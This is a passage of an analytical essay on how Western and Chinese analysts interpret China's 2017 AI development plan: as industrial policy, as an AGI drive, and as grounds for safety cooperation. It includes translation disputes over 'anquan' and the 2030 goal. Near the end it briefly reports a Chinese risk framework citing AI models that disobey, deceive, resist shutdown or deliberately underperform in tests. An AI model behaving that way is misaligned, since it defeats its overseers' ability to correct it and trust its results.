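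Ding's most detailed comparison was with biotechnology, where decades of state support had made China competent but not a leader in basic discovery. The Chinese government began in the 1980s with a modest programme, then created 30 key laboratories and a national centre to coordinate the work. One large research programme spent about 1.5 billion RMB on the field between 1986 and 2000. Thirty years on, Chinese scientists were doing notable work on cloning and viral epidemics, but only 2.5 per cent of the new molecules discovered between 2007 and 2015 came from China, against 56.3 per cent from the United States.

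AI policy might turn out better than biotechnology policy had, because the companies involved were much stronger. BGI, China's largest genetics company, raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised. In October 2017 Alibaba announced $15 billion (about 100 billion RMB) for AI-related research and development. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than sixty times what the large state programme had spent on biotechnology over 14 years.

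Ding also explained that the plan's industrial targets are for gross output, which counts sales between companies as well as sales to final customers, and so is higher than an industry's contribution to GDP. One market research firm expected the Chinese AI industry to produce about 15 billion RMB in 2017. If the State Council started from a similar figure, its target for 2020 meant a tenfold increase in three years. The boundary between the core industry and related ones is unclear, so Ding suggested using the 2016 programme, which listed technologies such as chips, sensors and computer vision as core and put smart vehicles and robots in other categories.

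Ding concluded that economic benefit was the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI. PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute had both estimated that China had more to gain from AI than any other economy, and McKinsey thought that machines could do 51 per cent of the country's work activities. These consultants' estimates of what China could gain are only indirect evidence of what its leaders wanted. Ding also reported that Chinese planners followed American AI policy closely. He wrote that they might have seen a contest between the two countries, or might have been using American strategy as a template. He warned that the second explanation could be wrong too, since analysts tend to assume that others react to events as they would themselves.

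### Four drivers and one index

To compare China with the United States, Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he found one to three measures that he could express as a share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weight to produce what he called the AI Potential Index. A score of 100 would mean that one country had all of the world's AI capability.

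| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); funding of companies making reprogrammable chips (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); funding of start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
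| **AI Potential Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as much as the United States on the index and was ahead only in data. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, had argued that data mattered most and would put China in the best position. Ding tested this with the index and found that data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. The figure calculated from his numbers is about 5.2 times.

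Ding acknowledged that the index is crude, calling it a first attempt and telling readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes than to the exact scores. He used the number of phone users as a proxy for data only because he could not find an American figure to compare with the Chinese estimates. That count leaves out the quality of the data and the hundreds of millions of people abroad who use American online services.

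The larger problem is in the hardware score, half of which depends on the funding of two small groups of companies that make reprogrammable chips. The score also leaves out GPUs, which Ding himself considered the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chip makers specialised in GPUs and none of the Chinese ten did, so he may have understated the American lead. Hardware accounts for much of the gap in the overall result. Without it, China would score about 21 and the United States about 28.

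Chinese start-ups received 11.3 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, so the choice of year matters a great deal. Ding used an estimate that put Chinese companies' share of total AI investment at 6.6 per cent, but he cited another that put it at 33 per cent. Using the second source for both countries raises China's score only to about 19 and leaves the American score at 33, so his main finding still holds.

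A simple average also implies that plenty of one thing makes up for a lack of another, but a laboratory with a lot of data and no good chips cannot do much with the data. A comparison of the two countries around 2017 also does not settle an argument about 2030. Kania and Schmidt could have accepted all of Ding's figures, because they were worried about where China was heading.

In 2019 Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. He no longer relied on a single score. According to CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, a summary of the testimony, he treated "national AI capabilities" as a fuzzy concept and broke it up in three ways, comparing the inputs and outputs of scientific research, the layers of the industry from basic technology to applications,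 and separate fields such as computer vision and language processing.

He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States in AI technology. The United States had lasting advantages in the quality of its research and researchers, in the basic layers of the industry and in key fields. This answered inflated estimates of Chinese strength better than the index had, because it showed where they went wrong. A country can have many papers, patents and popular applications and still depend on others for the underlying technology. In the same testimony, Ding called the 2017 plan the key guiding document of China's AI strategy, so he did not think the capability gap made the plan unimportant.

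### Standard language and real money

Officials acted on the plan even though its wording was conventional. In November 2017 a development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million RMB a year to recruit AI specialists and support innovation in the field. MOST allotted more than $100 million to medical devices that use AI. According to Triolo and Goodrich, however, government research money had so far come mostly from redirecting existing programmes. The government did not publish a total for AI research, so in early 2018 outsiders could not tell how much it had redirected. The plan also does not fully explain the growth in private funding, because the number of deals was already rising early in 2017.

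The vagueness that Creemers criticised may even have helped, because hundreds of loosely described tasks gave nearly every local official something to choose, while a precise plan would have left most of them with nothing to do. This made it easier both to spend and to waste money on AI across the country.

Even if the plan was industrial policy, it was not necessarily harmless. Creemers noted that China regards dependence on foreign technology as a security risk, so spending on a domestic chip industry serves both economic and strategic aims. At least three of the NDRC's 14 projects were for facial recognition, which the police were already using across the country. If the plan made Chinese companies richer and better at AI, the armed forces could also benefit, even if no official intended that when approving subsidies.

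Most of these analysts did not deny Beijing's ambition. Ding wrote that the plan clearly set out China's aim to lead the world in AI, and Triolo and Goodrich listed it as a roadmap for China to "dominate AI sector globally by 2030". Their main disagreement with those who saw a bid for primacy was over how much the Chinese state could control. They expected companies to set the direction, ministries and mayors to follow their own interests, and applications to advance faster than basic research or chips. The money they could trace was going to separate projects in cars, hospitals, factories and police stations. Companies had chosen many of these projects before the State Council wrote its list.

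## The reading that it began a drive for artificial general intelligence

Ding and Sheehan looked mostly at money, companies and local officials. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang looked at the research tasks in the plan and reached a different view of its purpose. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and Chang specialises in Chinese science. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), they argued that China's leaders wanted a first-mover advantage in AI and were backing a plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human cognition. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which they published through CSET with two colleagues in July 2023, went further, saying that China had announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI.

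The State Council had listed brain-inspired intelligence among its eight fields of basic theory. The list also contains the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Hannas and Chang wanted to know whether Chinese scientists were doing the research that a serious attempt at AGI would require.

Whether the plan began a drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on what counts as AGI. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) avoided the term where they could, because they found it ambiguous and too closely tied to human intelligence. They preferred "general AI", by which they meant software that can work on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether it is less capable than a person, about as capable, or more so. By 2025 they were using "AGI" freely and in its usual sense. They had translated the aim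 of one project in Wuhan as "autonomous and controllable general AI" in 2022, but in 2025 they translated the same Chinese words as "autonomously controllable AGI". By their earlier definition, a laboratory that wants more adaptable software is working on general AI, though it may have no plan to match human intelligence.

### The institutions and the papers

For the 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues used Chinese websites to list about 30 institutions, chosen for their standing, achievements, publications and declared aims. Ten were working on mainstream machine learning, ten on brain-inspired AI, and ten on brain-computer interfaces or chips that imitate neurons. They also included people who had spoken at AGI conferences since 2009 or whose papers they had found by keyword.

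Some of the declared aims were ambitious. In June 2021 Alibaba's research arm announced a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable values inside an AI system, and said it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. A South Korean newspaper reported that Huawei's five-year investment plan assumed general AI would arrive by 2030 and superintelligence later. But companies have commercial reasons to make such statements, and most of these came several years after the 2017 plan.

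Scientific papers are harder to inflate. For the 2023 study, the CSET team started from a dozen topics where AI still fell short of people or where brain science might help. They included memory, common sense, learning from a few examples, awareness, robotics and brain-like chips. The team searched Chinese and English databases for papers that scientists in China had published on these topics between 2018 and 2022, and removed pure neuroscience. Each remaining paper earned two points for an expert's approval and one each for a good journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. If a paper scored three or more, the team looked for other work by its authors. Further searches, including by leading scientists' names and funding codes, brought the collection to 850 papers.

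More than 2,000 people had written the papers, which together covered every topic. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. It also found that the work was concentrated in Beijing, where five institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total. That figure is probably too high, because it is the sum of the five institutions' separate counts and so counts a paper twice if its authors came from two of them.

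The collection is good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists work on hard problems in AI, but weaker evidence that they are trying to build AGI. Only 61 of the papers discuss AGI as such without working on one of the listed topics. The team included most of the others because it judged their subjects to be steps towards AGI. Researchers in other countries study the same subjects, and the team did not compare China with those countries. It also left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so the collection cannot show what share of Chinese AI research points towards AGI. CSET acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection.

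The dates also count against the view that the plan started this research. The 352 Chinese papers on similar topics that CSET examined in 2020 had an average publication date of 2016. Seven of the ten brain-inspired research institutions on the 2022 list already existed when the State Council released the plan. CSET itself noted that China was pursuing brain-inspired research at least three years before the central government recognised AI as a separate discipline.

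### Why the route matters

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge stock of existing text by predicting what comes next. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET (2025) acknowledged that many people regard such models as a path to general AI, or the only one, but they thought Chinese scientists were also trying other routes. A system that copied how people reason, use common sense and apply what they know to new problems might become more capable without needing ever more data and computing power.

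One approach to artificial general intelligence is to copy the brain's hardware. In 2020 a laboratory in Zhejiang built a computer with 792 chips that together imitate about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has, and it ran on 350 to 500 watts. Another approach is "embodiment", in which software acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from the results. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist who returned to China after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls his version "small data, big tasks". His agents have built-in values that give them reasons to explore their surroundings, whereas a language model learns from text that others have collected.

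If one of these methods worked, foreign analysts who watched only language models and advanced chips could miss it. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that China was challenging the conventional wisdom about how to reach AGI. In a 2020 survey by the CSET team, 74 per cent of the Chinese researchers who responded expected the brain-inspired route to lead to AGI.

The routes are less separate than this suggests. Zhu said in March 2025 that his work and large models were in "symbiosis", with the models supplying something like a subconscious. CSET also conceded that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest or most likely way to reach AGI.

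The plan does not clearly link brain-inspired AI with general AI either. CSET wrote that the State Council had asserted the value of brain-inspired AI as a path towards general AI. But the passage that Hannas and colleagues cited in 2022 for general AI is about "data-driven" models and comes under big-data intelligence, which the plan lists separately from brain-inspired intelligence.

### Wuhan

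In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) wrote that they believed Wuhan was already testing embodiment. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), Huawei and a local high-tech zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. A computing centre opened that month with a capacity of 100 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). By September 2024 it had 400 petaflops and was reportedly serving 300 companies. It also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model that works with images, sound and text.

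A second group arrived in November 2022, when Peking University led the founding of an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute's main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which millions of simulated people interact. Officials could use it to try out policies before adopting them, and Zhu said it could help them monitor population flow. The first version was out by October 2024.

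Hannas and colleagues saw the two projects as parts of one design. In their account, AI would help run the city and learn from the people it dealt with, which would make it better at running the city and eventually turn it into AGI. They expected the central government to extend the system to the rest of China if it worked. They also called AGI a national goal.

The computing centres, institutes and simulator exist, but that design is largely an interpretation of what developers, local newspapers and the city government said about them. Hannas and colleagues reported no test showing that contact with the city made an AI system more capable. They also cited a count of 995 "AI enterprises" in Wuhan in 2023, but explained in a note that these companies used AI services and did not necessarily make AI. Connecting about a thousand companies to AI services is what one would expect under the industrial-policy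 reading.

They cited a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as evidence of state backing. The section they quoted calls for realistic simulations with many interacting agents. It shows that the state wanted to fund this kind of research, but it does not mention Wuhan's simulator.

### The Jamestown argument

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, relied more on policy documents than on scientific papers. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argued that AGI had been an aim of Chinese policy since 2017, at first implicitly and later explicitly. He started with the disputed phrase in the plan and a passage on AI with "strong generalization capabilities", then traced the idea through two speeches by Xi Jinping, a series of local programmes and the AI+ policy of August 2025.

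Johnson argued that the Communist Party wanted both to apply AI and to build AGI, and that each goal supported the other. He was answering analysts who thought Beijing cared only about applications. Spreading AI through the economy brings growth and commercial value, which help keep the Party legitimate. Frontier research makes China less dependent on foreign technology and could lead to an AGI that the Party controls. The state pays for computing centres, research programmes and competitions, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. On this view, subsidies for factory robots or hospital software are not evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

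The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is his best example. Zhu founded it in 2020 with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education, and in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person. According to Hannas and colleagues, it was the first state AI institute with general AI in its name and planned to employ a thousand researchers. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

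Local governments followed with their own programmes. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI that covered shared computing power, training data and "new paths" to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan and held a competition with more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they set up locally. Inner Mongolia held a contest in Ulanqab, a city with large data centres, for more than 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice that divided general AI into subfields, including embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

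Johnson's account has problems with both 2017 and 2025. He quoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* from the 2017 plan, but later wrote that policy in 2017 and 2018 had stopped short of using the term. For 2025, he cited a meeting at the industry ministry where officials discussed "general large models" alongside models for particular industries, and he took this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But when contrasted with models for particular industries, "general" most naturally means that a model has many uses, and a company can sell such a model without trying to match human intelligence.

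### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that Chinese scientists sought AGI, that the state funded some of them, and that the 2017 plan made AGI a national goal.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese scientists sought AGI, some of them before the plan. Hugo de Garis ran an artificial brain project at Xiamen University from 2008 until about 2011, and a professor in Wuhan had organised annual Chinese conferences on AGI since 2016. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in 2019 that the move from narrow to general AI was an "inevitable trend".

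The state did fund some of this work, as BIGAI shows. From incomplete records, Hannas and colleagues counted 69 National Natural Science Foundation grants in 2018 for research linking AI and the brain, worth $8.1 million. They excluded two unusually large grants, one for more than $10 million. In the same year, a centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a brain-science park under Shanghai's city government with a budget of $1.5 billion. But governments pay for research on many subjects without making them national goals, and some of this money went to mapping the brain, which also has medical uses.

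CSET researchers answered this in a one-page summary of the 2023 study, writing that China was moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy" and that its scholars were working under a mandate to achieve a first-mover advantage. The mandate was real, but the plan's opening paragraph refers to a first-mover advantage in AI as a whole. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues had also answered that it was "irrelevant" whether the research led to human-level AI, because its effects on China's power would be comparable. That is a good reason to follow the research closely, but it does not help establish what the State Council intended in 2017.

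The incentives Sheehan described for local officials raise a similar doubt about the local programmes. By 2023 ChatGPT had made general AI fashionable, and a city with data centres to fill had good reason to hold a contest under that name. Hannas and colleagues would reply that China often tests national programmes in one place first. For example, a centre for high-technology start-ups that Wuhan opened in 1987 became a model for the country. Even so, a local trial shows what the central government may do next, and the trials Johnson listed began at least three years after the plan.

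The claim that the plan made AGI a national goal has the weakest support, because most of the evidence for it comes from later years and other events could explain it. Wang Jinqiao of CASIA, who directs one of the Wuhan institutes, said in 2021 that GPT-3, an American language model released the year before, had opened the way from specialised to general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues write that GPT-3 also inspired Zidong Taichu. GPT-3 may therefore have done more than the plan to turn CASIA towards general AI.

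The best reply to doubts about this reading is a statement by Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist who later became a vice-minister of science. In June 2021 he described a future in which brains and machines would combine their intelligence, and said that the plan's "hybrid enhanced intelligence" came from this idea. If he was right, at least one item in the plan had a more radical purpose than most foreign readers supposed. But he was speaking four years after the plan, and about joining people to machines, which is different from building a machine that equals them.

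In July 2025 the consultancy Sinolytics found in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* that China had not officially designated AGI as a national goal, although the idea had gained ground since the plan mentioned it. Johnson's own chronology is closer to this finding than his conclusion is, since he wrote that AGI was a distant "horizon" in 2017 and became an explicit policy goal only after 2020.

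In 2022 Hannas and colleagues warned that exaggerated fears of China could lead the United States into a crash programme and an unnecessary "AI arms race", just as false reports of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union had fed an earlier arms race. They wanted the American government to monitor Chinese research systematically, partly to prevent such a mistake. The following year CSET added that it would welcome contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI, and named safety as one of their shared concerns.

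## The reading that it gave grounds for cooperation on safety

Some people concerned with AI risk turned first to the plan's passages on risk. In the LessWrong thread of August 2017, Wei Dai retranslated the supervision clause in Part V and quoted the clause on law and ethics from the published English translation, but did not discuss the plan's targets or industries. Forum members have since given his comment 36 points and the post it answered 7, which suggests that others shared his interest.

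A strategist could use those two clauses to argue for cooperation. The State Council issued them with the same authority as the goal for 2030, and it described some of the risks as international. A foreign government or laboratory that wanted to talk about safety could quote the plan to Chinese officials.

### The promises in Part V

In its clause on law and ethics, the New Generation AI Development Plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It also called for early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and for officials to assess AI's possible harms and prepare for emergencies.

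The supervision clause adds an early-warning system, standard testing methods and a shared testing platform. These were to cover complexity, risk, uncertainty, economic impact and interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system produces a given result. Regulators would hold designers accountable and monitor products in use.

Under Part V of the plan, China would take an active part in the global governance of AI and deepen international cooperation on laws and rules, but no agency is assigned this work and no deadline is set. Part IV also includes international AI organisations and joint standards. That passage is about helping Chinese companies expand overseas, so some of the promised cooperation was commercial.

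### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, while security concerns attack by an enemy. Wei Dai's main complaint was that DigiChina's translators had chosen "security" throughout the supervision clause without considering the context.

| Chinese phrase | DigiChina | Wei Dai |
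|---|---|---|
| 安全监管 | security supervision | safety supervision |
| 安全防护体系 | security protection system | safety and security protection system |
| 安全可控 | secure and controllable | safe and controllable |
| 安全认证 | security certification | safety certification |

The word appears eight times in the clause, including the heading. Wei Dai chose "safety" four times, "security" three times (once for national security and twice for cybersecurity), and both words once. He evidently did not think the whole clause was about safety.

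"AI security certification" suggests a check that hackers cannot break into a product, while "AI safety certification" suggests a check that the product itself will do no harm, as with a new car. Both versions describe the same measures, but a reader looking for official Chinese interest in AI safety would find much more of it in Wei Dai's version.

DigiChina's own text supports him, since the translators rendered the same four characters, 安全监管, as "safety supervision" in the clause on law and ethics. The tests for uncertainty and interpretability also concern how a system behaves, which fits "safety" better.

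It is harder to tell whether the early-warning system concerns safety or security, because the drafters put it in the same sentence as national security and state secrets. Wei Dai and the translators at the Foundation for Law and International Affairs both wrote "safety" there. The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency, used the Japanese loanword for "security", although it translated "safe and controllable" with the ordinary Japanese word for safety. Wei Dai's correction holds for the clause as a whole, but the choice of "safety" for the early-warning system is a matter of judgement. DigiChina kept its wording. In October 2018 Graham Webster noted that the only change to the translation had been to the plan's English name.

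### "Robot alienation"

The plan's clause on law and ethics lists "robot alienation and safety supervision" as examples of major problems that countries share. David Krueger, another member of the LessWrong forum, asked what "robot alienation" was.

Wei Dai explained that the first character of *yihua* (异化) literally means "different" or "abnormal" and the second means "transform". Chinese writers typically use the word for Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers become estranged from their work and its products, and he thought this probably explained the translators' choice. When he searched the web for the full phrase, 机器人异化, he found little apart from the plan. He guessed that the drafters might have meant robots "developing alien/unaligned values", meaning values that conflict with what people want.

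If he was right, China's cabinet had proposed in 2017 that countries jointly study one of the main worries of AI risk strategists. The grammar slightly supports his guess, since the robots seem to be what changes. But a robot can become abnormal through a fault or tampering even if it has no values. Chinese scholars also have a separate expression for value alignment, 价值对齐, which Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue use in an article on AI governance. This is only weak evidence against his guess, because the drafters may not have known the expression in 2017.

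Krueger passed on a friend's alternative guess that the phrase referred to the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots. This fits the Marxist sense of the word, and the drafters did worry about jobs. But they used the ordinary word for employment in the supervision clause and in a clause on retraining, and had no obvious reason to switch to an obscure phrase in a sentence about international rules.

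Other translations do not make the meaning clear. Both English versions use "robot alienation", and NEDO kept the two Chinese characters without explaining them. The drafters did not define the phrase in the clause, and Wei Dai found hardly any other uses to compare it with. Neither guess has enough evidence to support an argument about Chinese policy.

### Ding's evidence on safety work in China

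In a short section on AI safety in his March 2018 report, Ding wrote that the plan was the first in which the Chinese government had outlined safety measures for AI. He cited the targets for 2025 and 2030 and added that the document contained no further specifics. This understates the plan's detail, since its supervision clause describes tests and a two-level system of regulation. However, the clause does not specify who would run the tests or what would count as passing.

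Ding found that few people at Chinese institutions took part in international work on AI safety. More than 150 people attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, but only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, had funded 37 safety researchers, and none of their work took place at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at a Chinese institution, the Chinese University of Hong Kong. These figures cover only Western-run projects, so they could leave out work that Chinese researchers were doing at home.

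Ding found some interest in AI safety within China. In November 2017, researchers from Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a book on AI as a national strategy. They discussed the Asilomar AI Principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much. The head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with legal problems before they arose.

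The book also called for China to move from follower to leader in AI legislation and regulation. Ding saw a similar ambition in technical standards, where a Huawei director had become chair of a new international committee on AI and Beijing was to host its first meeting. This ambition is compatible with cooperation, because a government that wants to write the rules has to join the talks. But it may also make agreement harder if every large country wants to lead.

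### Tse's case for working with China

Ding credited his points about low participation to Brian Tse, a policy affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2019 talk, Tse complained that people always mentioned China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030 but paid very little attention to its call for collaboration on security, ethics and governance. He drew his evidence from later or separate sources, though he could have cited the 2017 plan's own clauses. These sources included the Beijing AI Principles, which Chinese universities and companies supported, and work by Tencent's research institute. He also cited Fu Ying, an influential diplomat, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to humankind.

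Tse thought countries could work together to prevent accidents, misuse and a race to develop AI. As a precedent for cooperating on accidents, he cited a nuclear security centre in Beijing that the American and Chinese governments fund, where specialists exchange technical information. For misuse, he cited FIRST, an international body for sharing information about cyberattacks, which had ten American and eight Chinese members.

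He cited the 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber car as an example of the danger of racing. By his account, the car detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brakes because brakes that sensitive might make the company look bad next to its competitors. He suggested that leading AI laboratories consider copying the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI and start helping it.

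These precedents show that the two countries can cooperate on dangerous technology while competing in other fields. They are less useful as models for stopping a race, because each side would have to know that the other had slowed down. Tse called it an open question how to verify that a country had not used a particular AI technology. He also acknowledged leaving out industrial espionage and military-civil fusion, which would be among the first objections in Washington.

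Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng were the guests on Carnegie Council's podcast episode *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Its producers introduced it by claiming that safety work in China was much more advanced than people generally appreciated, and that international coordination was "therefore quite possible". But governments that regulate AI well at home may still not trust each other enough to coordinate.

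The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with extinction risk from AI, cited the plan in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as the earliest evidence for its claim that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI cited the whole document without pointing to a specific passage. The next official statement in the memo dates from July 2023, so its examples do not show consistency over the six years between.

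### Control by whom

The phrase "safe and controllable" doesn't specify who should have control. Wei Dai's translation brings to mind engineers keeping a machine within limits, but a sceptic can equally imagine a government doing the same to society. In Part I the drafters welcomed AI as a way to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and they expected it to play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. They mentioned social stability again when they discussed the risks.

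Control can also mean freedom from foreign suppliers. Chinese officials and engineers often use the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", for technology that China can make and run by itself. In 2021 Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen published an article in a series whose title combines this phrase with AI *anquan*. They wrote about ethics, including public trust and legal responsibility, and recommended that China take an active part in making international rules. Chinese experts could thus treat technological independence and ethical supervision as parts of one programme.

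Under the supervision clause, officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The drafters did not mention catastrophe or machines that escape human control, and reading either into "social ethics" would be a stretch. They called for laws that would "promote the development of AI", and they wanted safety rules for cars and robots partly so that companies could put the technology to use quickly.

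AI risk strategists can reply that a test may be useful whatever the government's motive for requiring it. An interpretability test, for example, could help reveal a dangerous system even if officials introduced it to protect jobs or public order. But this depends on what the testers look for, since checking that a chatbot does not offend the authorities gives no assurance that it will not deceive its users.

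### Safety measures since 2017

The office that carried out the plan acted on the clauses about ethics and international cooperation. It set up an expert committee on AI governance, partly to promote global governance. In June 2019 the committee published eight principles, which included safety and controllability, open cooperation, and respect for human values. In September 2021 it issued ethical norms expressly to implement the plan. These norms dealt mainly with fairness, bias, privacy and information leaks, which are closer to the "social ethics" in the 2017 plan than to the worries of AI risk strategists.

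Chinese officials have since been much more explicit about loss of control. MIRI quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, listed disobedience and deception by AI models in a risk framework that also covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly in tests. The meaning of these statements is clear, whereas Wei Dai had to guess what "robot alienation" meant. But the speech and the framework do not show how strictly anyone tests models.

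China also has a new body for international contacts on safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a coalition of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, the association's founders described it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the association's emergence a pivotal moment but warned of substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tensions.

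China has gone beyond statements of principle at home. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Tse discussed Chinese rules that require companies to test AI systems before deployment and label AI-generated content. The State Council also included "safe and controllable" among the general requirements of its August 2025 AI+ policy. The same policy set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030, which would leave regulators a great deal to supervise.

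CAICT, whose researchers had helped write the 2017 book, was cautious about how well China could do this. In a January 2026 report, it described defences against AI risks as still at an exploratory stage and wrote that testing and evaluation were becoming more difficult. The State Council had aimed to have the ability to assess and control those risks by 2025.

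## What the Chinese wording says about leadership and general AI

Wei Dai retranslated only the passages on risk, after noticing "some errors and awkwardness" in DigiChina's English. Translators also differ over two phrases that matter more to the argument about China's ambitions: the goal for 2030, which many readers have taken as a claim to first place in AI, and a research topic that may or may not refer to AGI.

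### One centre or several

In the Chinese original, the 2030 goal has two main clauses. China's AI theory, technology and applications are to reach a world-leading level overall (总体达到世界领先水平), and China is to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre".

Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", and most of its nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. A translator into English has to choose an article, and that choice affects how many such centres there can be. The adjective 主要 (*zhuyao*) is also ambiguous. It can mean "main", which usually suggests one centre, or "major", which can describe several. The drafters could have removed the doubt by writing 最主要 ("most important") or by adding 之一 ("one of"), but they did neither.

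DigiChina's translators, who included Kania and Triolo, chose "the world's primary AI innovation center". Kania wrote "premier" instead in her own 2017 article, and again, in quotation marks, in The Diplomat in February 2018. *National New Generation AI Plan*, a summary by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also puts "primary" in quotation marks, although the word is a translator's. Triolo and Goodrich quoted DigiChina's version and called the goal "attention-grabbing", though the translators' choice of adjective drew some of that attention.

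Chinese state media generally used weaker wording in English. *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (Zhang, 2017) reported the goal in *China Daily* on the day of the plan's release. *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, worded it in two ways. The most aggressive version is in *China's AI Ambitions*, by the European Chamber, a European business association in China.

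| Source | Wording of the 2030 goal | Room for other centres? |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Only lesser ones |
| Kania | "the world's premier AI innovation center" | Only lesser ones |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | Probably only lesser ones |
| Xinhua, describing the plan | "the world's major AI innovation center" | Unclear |
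| Xinhua, opening sentence | "a major global AI innovation center" | Yes |
| China's State Council, English summary | "a global innovation center in this field" | Yes |
| Zhang | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" | Yes |
| European Chamber | "the dominant global player in artificial intelligence" | Only under China's dominance |

China can be a major centre while American laboratories stay ahead, but it can be the primary or premier centre only if the United States comes second. The paraphrase "dominant global player" adds the idea of power over competitors, which is not in the Chinese sentence.

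The indefinite articles in the State Council's summary and in *China Daily* are good evidence of how official outlets presented the goal to foreigners, but weaker evidence of what the drafters meant, because a government may prefer to sound modest abroad. Zhang's report also contains slips such as "an guideline", so its use of articles is weak evidence. Two days after the release, in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice-minister of science Wang Zhigang linked the plan to making China "a global leader in science and technology". This aim is broader, and again one that several countries could achieve.

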